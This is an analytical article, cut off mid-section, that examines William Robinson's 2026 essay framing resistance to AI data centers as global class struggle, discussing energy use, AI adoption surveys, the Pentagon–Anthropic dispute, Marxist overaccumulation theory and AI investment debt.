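# The AI Data Center Fight as Global Class Struggle: William I. Robinson's June 2026 Essay and the Debate Around It

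## The data center boom and the June 2026 essay

*The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is the Newest Frontier of Global Class Warfare* is a short essay by William I. Robinson, a sociologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The nonprofit news site Truthout published it on 23 June 2026. Robinson argues that people fighting new data centers, from Utah to the Malaysian state of Johor, are waging a working-class struggle against a ruling class that operates across borders, and that artificial intelligence (AI) is making that class stronger.

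### What an AI data center is

A data center is a building full of networked computers, together with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Large computing facilities date back to the 1940s, long before the current AI boom, and email, bank records and streaming video all depend on them today. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a guide for members of the US Congress, applies the term to anything from a closet of servers in an office to a group of buildings. This broad usage is one reason counts vary so much. Wiseman (2026), in an explainer on a Penn State website, cites a Pew Research Center estimate of more than 3,000 data centers operating in the United States, with over 1,500 more in development as of April 2026.

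The disputed projects stand out for their size, which the industry measures mostly in electric power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, puts a traditional data center at 10 to 25 megawatts. A "hyperscale" center, the largest class, exceeds 100 megawatts and by the usual industry definition holds at least 5,000 servers. The Congressional Research Service calculates that 100 megawatts, supplied day and night, would power roughly 80,000 American homes. Some new hyperscale sites reach 1,000 megawatts, or one gigawatt, which would power about 800,000 homes.

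Most of this is due to the chips. An ordinary server relies on central processing units (CPUs), which have power ratings of 150 to 350 watts in the Congressional Research Service's (CRS) examples. AI work runs mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for rendering video. An AI model is roughly a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers using huge amounts of data. Both training and everyday use rely on arithmetic that can be split into many small pieces, and a GPU can do many of them at once. It draws up to 700 watts and is rarely idle during training. Imran Latif and colleagues, whose 2024 measurements CRS reports, trained a large model for eight hours on a machine with eight advanced GPUs. The chips ran at 93% of capacity on average and used 62 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an American household uses in two days.

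Leading AI companies use far more than eight chips. They train a large model across hundreds of GPUs or more, packed close together because the chips must constantly exchange results. This concentrates the demand for electricity in one place. By 2027, a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

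Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, and a chip that gets too hot slows down to avoid damage. Operators carry the heat away with chilled air or with a liquid, usually water. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), evaporating water in a cooling tower saves electricity but consumes the water, while air-cooled chillers save water but need more power. An operator who saves water to placate neighbors may therefore add to the load on the grid. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling at about 7% of electricity use in an efficient hyperscale center and over 30% in a less efficient one that a company runs for itself.

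Few companies can pay for buildings like these. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among the companies known as hyperscalers, control most of the world's hyperscale infrastructure, according to a paper from the South Dakota Legislature. The largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, much of it for data centers. Independent developers also assemble land and seek permits, and some data centers rent space to many tenants, so residents can end up fighting a company they have never heard of.

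### Opposition before the essay

Supporters credit data centers with economic growth, jobs and a broader tax base. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) notes in a policy brief that critics dispute those benefits. Critics also worry about strain on water and power supplies, noise, and possible increases in household utility bills.

In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer Natelli Investments planned six buildings, each about 70 feet tall, on some 190 acres. Residents petitioned and attended public meetings, and early in 2026 the company withdrew its applications. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, reports that Natelli blamed changes to a zoning ordinance. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*.

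The research firm Data Center Watch tracks local disputes over data centers in the United States. According to its *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. That is roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months, with groups in 49 states by the end of March.

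The dollar figure needs care because it combines delays with cancellations. In a case like Wake County's, it is also hard to tell how much of the setback protesters caused and how much came from planning rules or a grid with no spare capacity. The growth in the number of groups is stronger evidence of growing opposition, though some of it may reflect more thorough tracking.

Developers had moved beyond established hubs such as Northern Virginia into rural areas, where residents and officials had little experience with large data centers. In some places, a rumor of a project was enough to start an organized campaign against it. By June, seven in ten Americans polled said they would oppose a data center near their home, and legislators in 14 states had proposed temporary bans on new data center construction.

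The disputes continued after the essay came out. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion from April to June. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) estimates that $64 billion in investment was halted from July to September. Each figure is about half the first quarter's total. McLaren nonetheless writes that cancellations doubled, and the mismatch probably depends on whether delays are counted.

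### The essay and its author

Truthout published Robinson's piece under "News Analysis". ScheerPost, another left-wing site, republished it in full the next day, as Truthout's Creative Commons license allows. On 29 July, La Haine published a shortened Spanish version, *Resistencia global al 'boom' de los centros de datos*. It compares the likely effect of AI with that of the discovery of fire, a comparison that does not appear in the English version.

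Robinson came to the subject through his work as an investigative journalist in Central America, according to the Great Transition Initiative's profile *William I. Robinson*. He received his doctorate in sociology in 1994 and has taught at Santa Barbara since 2001. The two earliest books in Robinson's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), from 1987 and 1992, deal with US intervention in Nicaragua. *Promoting Polyarchy* (1996) widened the subject to US power in general, and *A Theory of Global Capitalism* (2004) set out the theory he has applied ever since, notably in *Global Capitalism and the Crisis of Humanity* (2014) and *The Global Police State* (2020). The theory holds that since the late twentieth century, capitalism has changed from a collection of national economies trading with one another into a single system, with production, finance and a capitalist class organized across borders. He summarized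 the idea in the title of a 2024 article, "Imperialism is a Global Class Relation, not a Nation-State Relation". Robinson's *Epochal Crisis* (2025) adds that this system is running out of ways to renew itself, and its *Introduction* (2025) describes a new round of restructuring built on digital technology and finance, which is where AI fits in. Reviewers mostly praised the book. Sebastian Hoppe, in *International Affairs*, called it provocative and urgent but thought a reader could share the diagnosis of exhaustion without accepting the whole of its "all-encompassing architecture".

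### Capital and class in the Marxist sense

The essay uses Marxist terms without defining them. Marxists use "capital" to mean wealth that its owner uses to gain more wealth, normally by hiring people to produce something for sale, whereas in ordinary speech it means money or perhaps machinery. Marx wrote this process as M–C–M′, where money (M) buys commodities (C), including other people's labor, and selling what those workers make brings in a larger sum (M′). A chip in a data center whose owner rents out computing by the hour is capital in this sense, but the same chip in a laptop on a kitchen table is not.

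Accumulation is the reinvestment of profit, as when the earnings of one data center help pay for the next. Marxists attribute it mainly to competition rather than greed. A firm that stops reinvesting loses ground to competitors that continue, so owners have little choice.

Class depends on ownership. The capitalist class lives off owning the means of production, including land, factories, server halls and controlling blocks of shares. The working class owns none of these and has to sell its labor for a wage.

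Robinson also refers to the "popular classes", alongside the working class. The phrase echoes the Spanish *clases populares*, the common people, and usually includes people who are poor or insecure but not regular wage earners, such as small farmers, street vendors and people without work. Robinson does not say in the essay exactly whom he means. Schools for Chiapas' *Epochal Crisis*, a review of the book, quotes a passage in which he writes of the "popular masses" and "the majority in global society", which suggests a very broad group.

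Americans usually define class by something other than ownership. Pollsters and newspapers tend to sort people by income or by whether they finished college, and "working class" then suggests manual or badly paid jobs. The two definitions can classify the same person differently. A software engineer who earns $250,000 but would miss a mortgage payment after a few months without a salary is a worker by ownership and upper-middle-class by income. The owner of a struggling laundromat with two employees may earn less than her customers, but she belongs to the owning class, though only just. Some people are hard to place under either definition, such as a farmer who works his own land and could sell 200 acres of it to a developer. Marxists have long argued over such cases, and the essay does not discuss them.

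Much of the essay's thesis depends on how class is defined. If class means ownership, most adults in a rich country are working class, so almost any large local movement will consist mainly of workers, and the claim about data center protests is close to true by definition. If class means income or education, testing the claim would require finding out who attends the county hearings. The thesis also faces a difficulty within Marxism. People mostly object to a data center as neighbors and electricity customers, and it takes some argument to show that they are acting as a class, as strikers at a factory plainly are.

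### A theory with illustrations

The essay is a news analysis of about two thousand words. Robinson asserts a theory and illustrates it with examples from many countries. Interpreting the protests through this theory, he writes that resistance to data centers "constitutes working class struggle from below". He offers no data on what the protesters own or earn, does not consider other explanations of their motives, and names no finding that would count against his view. That is normal for a news analysis, which has no room to test a theory. His full defense of the theory is in his books.

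Some of the essay's facts are slightly off, which limits how far they can be relied on. Citing a United Nations report, Robinson writes that AI will require 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. The IEA projected that same number for all the world's data centers, including the many servers not used for AI. He also writes that hyperscale centers "generate" upward of a gigawatt, when they consume it. Correcting these errors doesn't change his argument about class, because he didn't derive it from the numbers.

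## The essay's argument, step by step

Robinson doesn't lay out his argument in order. Its steps lie between statistics and examples, most of them in the middle of the essay, and they come to six:

1. AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy as electricity did, and states, firms and people depend on it.
2. That dependence gives the technology's owners structural power.
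3. The owners form one bloc of big technology companies, global finance and the military.
4. The bloc's expansion seizes land, energy and minerals.
5. The bloc uses AI to deskill, displace and police workers.
6. So resistance to data centers "constitutes working class struggle from below".

Robinson puts the most effort into the first step. He defines the term, lists spending totals going back to 1970 and gives survey figures on how many organizations use AI. He gives the second step little more than a sentence, claiming that dependence on AI hands "enormous structural power" to those who control it. He gives no example of an owner getting its way because of that dependence. He also mostly asserts the third step, backing it with Joe Biden's farewell warning about a "tech industrial complex".

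Robinson gives plenty of examples for the fourth, such as a Utah project twice the area of Manhattan, but his support is weaker when he extends it to Venezuela, Iran and the civil wars in Congo and Sudan, because he doesn't explain what AI contributed to any of them. For the fifth, he cites a report that some of the workers behind ChatGPT were homeless, and he predicts a "jobs apocalypse".

Robinson opens his conclusion, the sixth step, with "Seen in this light", which is more an invitation to view the protests a certain way than an inference. None of the first five steps mentions the protesters, so he needs a further premise, something like "people who resist harm done by this bloc are taking part in the struggle of the working class". He never states this premise, which many Marxists would readily accept but most other readers would want him to argue for.

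Given that extra premise, step 4 is enough to make a town's resistance a class struggle if a data center drains the town's water for its owners' profit. This holds whether or not hospitals depend on AI and whether or not Wall Street and the Pentagon belong to one bloc. Steps 1 to 3 matter for the bigger claim in the essay's title, that the fight is global and against a single ruling class. Step 5 fits awkwardly because it concerns workers most directly, and the people who label data for AI companies are mostly not the people at a county zoning hearing. It supports the conclusion only where protesters are fighting AI itself as well as the data center.

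### Does using AI mean depending on it?

Robinson reports that 78% of organizations surveyed used AI in 2024, up from 55% a year earlier. He calls this "growing dependence on AI", though the survey measured only use.

Robinson credits the 78% figure to Stanford University, but it comes from the consulting firm McKinsey and is the share of survey respondents who said their organization used AI in at least one business function. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reprints it with the warning that such results are self-reported and "directional rather than comprehensive". Robinson also writes that China had the fastest growth, at 27 percent. China's share actually rose by 27 percentage points, from 48% to 75%, and the share for the group of "developing markets" that includes India and South America rose by 28 points. If anything, the correct numbers better support his claim that AI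 is spreading beyond the rich countries.

In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the latest edition of McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues found an even higher figure: 89% of respondents in May and June 2026 reported regular use in at least one function. McKinsey has asked about "regular use" only since 2025 and before that asked whether an organization had adopted AI at all, so looser wording doesn't explain the rise. In 2017 it counted only companies that used AI in a core part of the business or at scale, which was much closer to a measure of dependence, but it dropped that standard the following year.

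US government surveys give far lower numbers. About one firm in five used AI in spring 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares three surveys from late 2025 and tries to explain why they disagree.

| What the survey counts | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
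| Respondents worldwide whose organization uses AI in some function (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 78% |
| Respondents worldwide whose organization regularly uses AI in some function (Tinkoff and colleagues) | May–June 2026 | 89% |
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | Early May 2026 | 20% |
| US workers employed at firms that have adopted AI (Allen) | November 2025 | 78% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work (Allen) | November 2025 | 41% |
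| US workers who use generative AI for work daily (Allen) | November 2025 | 12% |

Firm size explains part of the gap. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and the Census Bureau counts each of them once. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of the total but employ over half the workforce, and they use AI much more. McKinsey's sample leans heavily toward such companies. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that 36% of its respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. But size can't be the whole explanation, because only 37% of firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census Bureau may count only substantial use, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI. The 20% figure fairly describes American businesses of all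 sizes, but it is less clear what the 89% figure describes.

Neither number measures dependence on AI. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, contrasts a business that needs AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service. Both count as users, but if the second lost AI, it could go back to having employees handle customer service.

Evidence on how firms use AI suggests that most are closer to the second kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks they were already doing. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 44% of organizations using AI were expanding its use across the organization, and only 37% of respondents credited it with any effect on operating profit. A fifth said that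 costs had limited their use of AI. This doesn't prove that they can do without it, since firms also limit their use of electricity to save money, even though they depend on it.

Robinson's first step is stronger if he means digital technology in general, including cloud computing and payment systems, and he often writes of "these technologies" rather than AI alone. Hospitals and governments plainly can't function without digital technology, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of it. But that dependence is older than the AI boom, and it would exist even if nobody built another AI data center. Robinson is right that institutions are coming to depend on AI in particular, but it is too early to say that many already do. He is inconsistent on this point, writing that AI "is fast becoming" a general-purpose technology and, two paragraphs later, that many institutions "are now dependent"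 on it.

### Structural power and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Structural power is influence that comes from others' dependence on what one controls, without lobbying or threats. A legislature that cuts taxes on data centers because it fears losing them to the next state is responding to structural power, even if no company asked for the cut. The data center in Saline, Michigan, by contrast, went ahead because of a lawsuit, not because the town needed AI. The developers sued the town of 3,000 and forced a settlement, according to Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026).

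Robinson's account conflates two kinds of dependence. A hospital may depend on AI as a service, while a government may depend on AI companies for investment and growth. Adoption surveys are evidence only about dependence on the service. His claim that digital investment produced nearly all US economic growth in 2025 concerns dependence on the investment. If that claim is even roughly right, the second step of his argument could hold in a country where few firms use AI for anything important.

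A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 was an unusually direct test of dependence on the service. Anthropic had won a $200 million defense contract in July 2025, and its AI model, Claude, became the first approved for classified networks. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In response, the government labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out. Fortune (2026) reported the Pentagon's position that no vendor may restrict the lawful use of "a critical capability".

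Moving off Anthropic's products was hard for the Pentagon. Its AI chief said it would take more than a month just to start replacing those in use in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) gives a much longer estimate for the full replacement. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the technical swap would take minutes, but retraining the people who had learned to rely on Claude would take far longer.

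The military did depend on Claude, at least for a while, and the government cut the company off anyway. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defense work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic did win a separate case over a parallel designation, but it did so through the courts, like the developers in Saline. That ruling was still in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

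Robinson could reply that the Pentagon was looking for other companies' models, so it was only changing suppliers within the industry. In his theory structural power belongs to a class, so one firm's defeat doesn't refute it. This seems fair, but it requires the owners to want roughly the same things, and rivals' readiness to step in weakened Anthropic. The second step therefore depends on the third, the claim that the owners form one bloc, which Robinson mostly asserts.

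Having several suppliers may also protect customers less than it appears to. On 3 September 2026, outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for more than an hour. Ticong (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that a second provider is little help to a business when several fail together. The companies identified no common cause, so the overlap may have been a coincidence. The Slovenian magazine Monitor remarked that the world, surprisingly, did not stop. But an outage of a few hours reveals little about how much people depend on these services, since a hospital with a generator can get through a short power cut and still depend on the grid.

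Over time, technical change could weaken the owners' hold. Schneier on Security points out that Chinese labs are making advanced models smaller and cheaper to run, and that users are shrinking freely downloadable models further. A company that can run a good model on its own machines has much less to fear from a supplier. But nearly a third of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organizations had skipped buying some software because AI coding tools let them build it themselves. That frees them from a software vendor but ties them more closely to an AI company, unless they run their own models.

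### Three readings of "working class struggle"

Robinson's conclusion can mean at least three things. It may mean that the people harmed by data centers are harmed by capital, whatever they do for a living. It may mean that most of those who resist are workers. Or it may mean that those who resist see themselves as a class facing an opponent. Marxists capture part of this distinction by separating a class "in itself", which exists because of its place in the economy, from a class "for itself", whose members know they are a class and act accordingly.

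A farmer who owns 300 acres and hires two people every harvest might fight a data center planned next door because she is afraid for her well. By position she is in the struggle, since a company seeking profit threatens the water she lives on. By composition she isn't a worker, because she owns land and employs people. Her consciousness may not be class consciousness either. She may tell the county board that she is defending private property and a rural way of life, and she might be annoyed to hear the word "class". A year of meetings could change her mind about that, even if her land and her well stayed the same.

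Robinson's first five steps support only the claim about position. Facts about minerals or the Pentagon can't show who came to the hearing or what they thought they were doing there. Testing the claim about position would mean looking at who bears the burden of a project's water use, noise and electricity bills, who profits, and whether the harm comes from the pursuit of profit. The last question matters because a publicly owned data center with the same fans would be just as loud.

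Records of where projects go after a town rejects them would also help. Black Agenda Report argues that developers typically look for places with less political power, often with more Black, immigrant, poor or working-class residents. If the records confirmed this, they would be good evidence that the harm follows class. They would also create a problem for Robinson, because one community's victory would send the data center to another, making it harder to call their fights a single struggle.

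Determining the movement's class composition would require a survey of the people who attend hearings and sign petitions, with questions about their jobs and property. Polls of the general public can't replace it, because most people who dislike data centers never go to a meeting. Writers on the left tend to skip this step. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) says that "working-class communities are rising up", and its opening examples include suburban homeowners in Festus, Missouri. Those homeowners may well be workers in the Marxist sense, since the house someone lives in isn't capital, but somebody would have to ask them about their work and property to find out.

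Whether protesters are class-conscious can be judged by what they say and demand, and perhaps above all by what they do when the developer offers better terms or moves to the next county. In The New Republic's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We’ve All Been Waiting For*, Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says many people join because a proposal appears with little notice. Finn also lists pollution, traffic, water and electricity bills. The article's author, not Finn, adds that these are "also fights about class power".

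Some organizers do talk about a common opponent. Krystal Two Bulls of the Indigenous group Honor the Earth described a "big techno-feudal battle" to Truthout, whose article also mentions Trump voters going door to door over electricity costs and water shortages. Convergence, a magazine for left-wing organizers, reports that Black neighborhoods in Memphis have joined with mostly white communities across the state line in Mississippi, and it treats a lasting multiracial movement as an opportunity organizers could still lose. Robinson is more confident, writing that a global movement is emerging "to push back against the billionaire tech oligarchs", but the protesters he mentions in Johor, Malaysia, were asking for compensation for dust and noise.

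## Capital accumulation: why the money goes into data centers

Robinson writes that AI is "deepening worldwide webs of accumulation", but his essay doesn't explain why so much capital is going into data centers rather than, say, housing or railways. His books explain this through overaccumulation, a condition in which there is more capital than its owners can invest profitably. The word never appears in the essay, but the idea makes much of it easier to follow.

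### Overaccumulation in Robinson's books

Robinson describes the mechanism in *Global Capitalism and the Crisis of Humanity* and *The Global Police State*. Competition pushes each firm to hold down wages and replace workers with machines. From the 1970s on, firms could also move production abroad, which weakened unions. Profits recovered. But workers are also customers, and when their pay lags behind what they produce, they can't buy all of it. Firms then have large profits and little reason to invest them in making more of the same goods.

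Suppose a shoe company earns $1 billion in profit, but its factories already make as many shoes as people can afford. Plenty of people may still need shoes, but they don't have the money to buy them, so another factory would mostly add to the unsold stock. The company instead puts the money into a fund, whose managers look for another profitable investment. Overaccumulation is this situation across a whole economy.

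Robinson describes several outlets for the surplus. Investors speculate in property and shares. They lend to households and governments, which keeps sales up until the debts come due. They also profit from wars, prisons, border controls and surveillance, which he calls "militarized accumulation". Because governments pay for these, investors can make money from them even when consumers have little to spend. Digital technology is the newest outlet. Building it absorbs a lot of capital now, but if automation puts people out of work, even fewer people will be able to buy what firms produce.

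### Two Marxist rivals

John Bellamy Foster, the editor of the American socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, traces the surplus to monopoly. In *The Fetishism of AI*, he calls the present system "monopoly-finance capital". The theory goes back to Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy's *Monopoly Capital* (1966). In their account, a few giant firms dominate each major industry and avoid undercutting one another. They keep prices up as their costs fall, so profits grow faster than the firms can usefully invest them, and the economy tends to stagnate. Occasionally a huge new technology absorbs the surplus, as the railways did in the nineteenth century. Foster compares AI with the railways. He also stresses the role of credit, arguing that the hyperscalers would have needed many years to reach their current spending out of profits alone.

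*Beyond techno-feudalism* (2026), an article in *Capital & Class*, offers the same general reading. Foster's version is close to Robinson's, but Foster writes mainly about American monopolies and Robinson about a transnational class.

The theory doesn't easily explain how fast these firms are spending. Baran and Sweezy expected monopolists to add capacity cautiously, because excess capacity drives prices down. The hyperscalers are adding it as fast as they can get chips and power, which looks more like competition than cartel behavior. Foster could answer that railway companies also raced one another before the survivors divided the market. If so, monopoly may be a better description of the industry's future than an explanation of its current spending.

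Scott Timcke, a researcher at the University of Johannesburg, doubts that AI can do for capitalism what the railways did. Timcke's *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, published in the journal *tripleC*, argues that investment in AI is a response to crisis and can't support a stable regime of accumulation. Such a regime is a long period in which institutions and markets work together well enough to keep profits coming.

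His argument starts from Marx's claim that only labor creates surplus value, the part of what workers produce that they don't receive in wages. Marx wrote the rate of profit as s/(c + v), where s is surplus value, c is spending on machines and materials, and v is spending on wages. If a firm's c, v and s are each $100, its rate of profit is 50%. If c rises to $400 and the rest stays the same, the rate falls to 20%. This shift is extreme in AI, because chips and electricity cost far more than the workforce. Timcke puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $5 million in 2020 and GPT-4 at about $100 million in 2023. He calls such figures consistent with Marx's theory, but not proof of it.

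AI companies must also charge enough to cover their investment, and Timcke thinks competition and free models will prevent this. The result would be an unusual form of overproduction, of computing capacity rather than goods. He expects it to end in bankruptcies, consolidation into one or two giants, or something like a regulated utility, each of which would destroy a good deal of capital.

Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject the claim that only labor creates value, and without it the first half of Timcke's argument fails. The second half could still be right, but it also has problems. He writes that serving additional users costs almost nothing, but also that OpenAI loses money on each request. Both can be true only if OpenAI charges almost nothing, and if serving users were that cheap, companies wouldn't need nearly so many data centers. His suggestion that progress in AI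 may be reaching a plateau looks weaker now, because models have kept improving quickly.

Some of his financial figures are also out of date. At one point he judges Anthropic by a valuation of $61 billion and annual revenue of $5 billion, but his introduction gives about $965 billion and $47 billion for mid-2026. The newer figures partly support him, because the valuation rose from about 12 times revenue to about 20 times. But Anthropic's revenue also grew ninefold, which makes it a poor example of weak demand.

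Timcke also mentions the geographer David Harvey's argument that surplus capital escapes a glut by moving to new places and, through credit, into projects that pay off only years later. A data center in rural Michigan absorbs capital in both ways. But it may not relieve the glut for long, because while a railway can last a century, the chips in a data center may need replacing within several years.

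### Investing for expected demand

The non-Marxist explanation is simpler and doesn't require a worldwide glut of capital. A company builds a data center because it expects customers to pay more for computing than it costs to provide, including the cost of borrowing. It may also fear losing those customers to a rival that builds first.

Anthropic's results are evidence of demand for AI. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was nearly 50% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that it took in more cash than it spent. Most of its customers are civilian. Its former $200 million contract with the Pentagon equaled less than half a percent of the $47 billion in annual revenue that Timcke reports. Anthropic is only one company, and others do far more military work, but its example counts against Robinson's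 claim that "the whole thrust" of investment worldwide is shifting to AI-driven militarization.

Demand may still not arrive when expected. Mills reports that Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the AI company Reflection AI, thinks businesses may need "a decade or two decades" to redesign their work around AI. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* suggests the boom may be just a temporary spike, because smaller and cheaper models could reduce the need for centralized computing.

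Expected demand explains why investors choose data centers over shoe factories, but not why so much money was available to invest. Overaccumulation explains the available money but does little to explain the choice of data centers, since investors with a surplus could have bought gold. The two explanations could both be partly true. They conflict over whether the economy had other good uses for the money, which is difficult to observe.

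### The spending and the debt

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent a combined $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $360 billion in 2025, according to the Bloomberg figures that Foster uses. Early in 2026 they planned to spend $650 billion that year. By the end of October their plans had risen to as much as $740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, also counts as much as $88 billion from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI, for a total of $828 billion. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

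A chart by the blogger Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the buildout at 3.6% of US GDP, compared with peaks of 2.2% for the railroads and 1.1% for the internet and telecom boom. He must be counting other investors besides the five companies, because their $828 billion is only about 2.8% of a roughly $30 trillion economy, and they spend some of it abroad. Even 2.8% would exceed his peak for the railroads.

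The companies can no longer pay for all this out of current income. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that all five companies except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. They are borrowing to cover part of the difference. Mills writes that a third of AI capital spending now comes from debt, although the Goldman Sachs forecast she links to is for 2027.

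The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by financially strong companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The industry, including chipmakers and data center operators, is borrowing more through bonds than the British government. Dina (2026), in *Not everybody always wins*, counts AI debt more broadly, at about $450 billion by the start of October.

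Besides issuing bonds, the companies have signed long leases, agreed to buy chips and power in future years, and guaranteed other companies' loans. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank puts the total, including the bonds, at slightly over $4 trillion. Some of these commitments would cost nothing if all went well, so the figure measures the companies' potential exposure rather than their borrowing.

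The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If that company fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a buyer. The Bank worries most that stress in one part of the financial system will spread to others through such links. It also credits AI investment with supporting global growth, and it doesn't predict a crash.

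Lenders had already become more cautious. AI-related debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, and JPMorgan confirmed that it was tightening credit. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Some investors welcomed the caution. In *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, Ma (2026) quotes a Wall Street veteran who considers tighter financing "healthy for the durability of the AI boom".

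### What the equipment has to earn

Suppose a company spends $200 billion on chips and other equipment that will last five years. The equipment loses $40 billion in value each year as it wears out or becomes obsolete, which accountants call depreciation. If investors want a yearly return of 10% on the original outlay, the company needs another $20 billion. So the equipment must earn about $60 billion a year before depreciation.

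Those earnings are what remains after the company has paid for electricity, staff and repairs. If running costs take 40% of revenue, customers have to pay $100 billion a year. If the equipment lasts three years, the required earnings rise from $60 billion to about $87 billion. If the company spends $200 billion every year, after five years it owns $1 trillion of equipment and has to earn $300 billion a year from it.

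The research firm Gartner expects that through 2030, AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure and take in no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Mills treats this as a massive gap between spending and returns. The gap is somewhat less alarming than it looks, because equipment bought in 2029 or 2030 will bring in most of its revenue after 2030. Foster reports that five technology companies spent $561 billion on AI from 2023 to 2025 and took in $35 billion from it. His comparison has the same weakness, because some of that equipment was only months old at the end of 2025. Still, Gartner's $3.6 trillion is revenue, not earnings, so the companies would have to grow very quickly after 2030 to earn the returns in the example.

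### Did digital investment produce nearly all US growth?

Robinson writes that "nearly 100 percent" of US economic growth in 2025 came from investment in digital technologies. The closest estimate Foster cites is from a Harvard economist, who calculated that US GDP would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of that year without data centers. Fortune reported the calculation in October 2025.

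That covers six months, and data centers' share of growth depends on how much the rest of the economy grew. If data centers add one percentage point, they account for 91% of growth when the rest of the economy adds 0.1 points, but 40% when it adds 1.5. Their share can therefore be very high in a weak half-year even without an unusual amount of building.

Robinson's own numbers make the claim look doubtful for the full year. He writes that annual US investment in digital technologies topped $800 billion in 2020 and reached $1.5 trillion by early 2026, a rise of about $700 billion over more than five years. A $30 trillion economy growing by 2%, roughly the US rate in 2025, adds about $600 billion in a year. Digital investment could supply nearly all of that only if most of its increase since 2020 came in 2025. Price changes make this comparison rough, but the gap is large.

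Imports reduce the share further. GDP measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. If an American company spends $100 billion on a data center, including $70 billion on imported chips and equipment, investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $70 billion, so GDP rises by only $30 billion. Counting the investment but ignoring the imports makes the data center's direct contribution to growth look more than three times as large as it is.

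Foster cites a different estimate, from economists at S&P Global, who attributed 80% of the increase in "final private domestic demand" in the first half of 2025 to data centers and related high-tech spending. This measure combines household consumption with private investment in buildings, equipment and software. It leaves out government spending, inventories and trade, so in the example the data center would count for the full $100 billion. The figure shows what American households and businesses spent more on. Foster doesn't claim that AI produced 80% of economic growth, and the figure doesn't mean that.

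This kind of subtraction doesn't show what would have happened without the buildout. Some of the electricians and capital would have gone to other projects, which makes AI's real contribution smaller. But the boom also raised share prices, and people who feel richer tend to spend more, which makes the contribution larger.

Robinson's claim is too strong for 2025 as a whole. It would be fairer to say that digital investment accounted for most of the increase in private spending in the first half of the year. The weaker claim is probably still enough to support his point about structural power, since even a third of growth would be a lot for a government to lose.

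### What would tell the explanations apart

If the world has more capital than profitable uses for it, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be low. The Bank of England suggests that AI investment may now be pushing them up by adding to the demand for capital, which seems more consistent with a scarcity of capital than a surplus.

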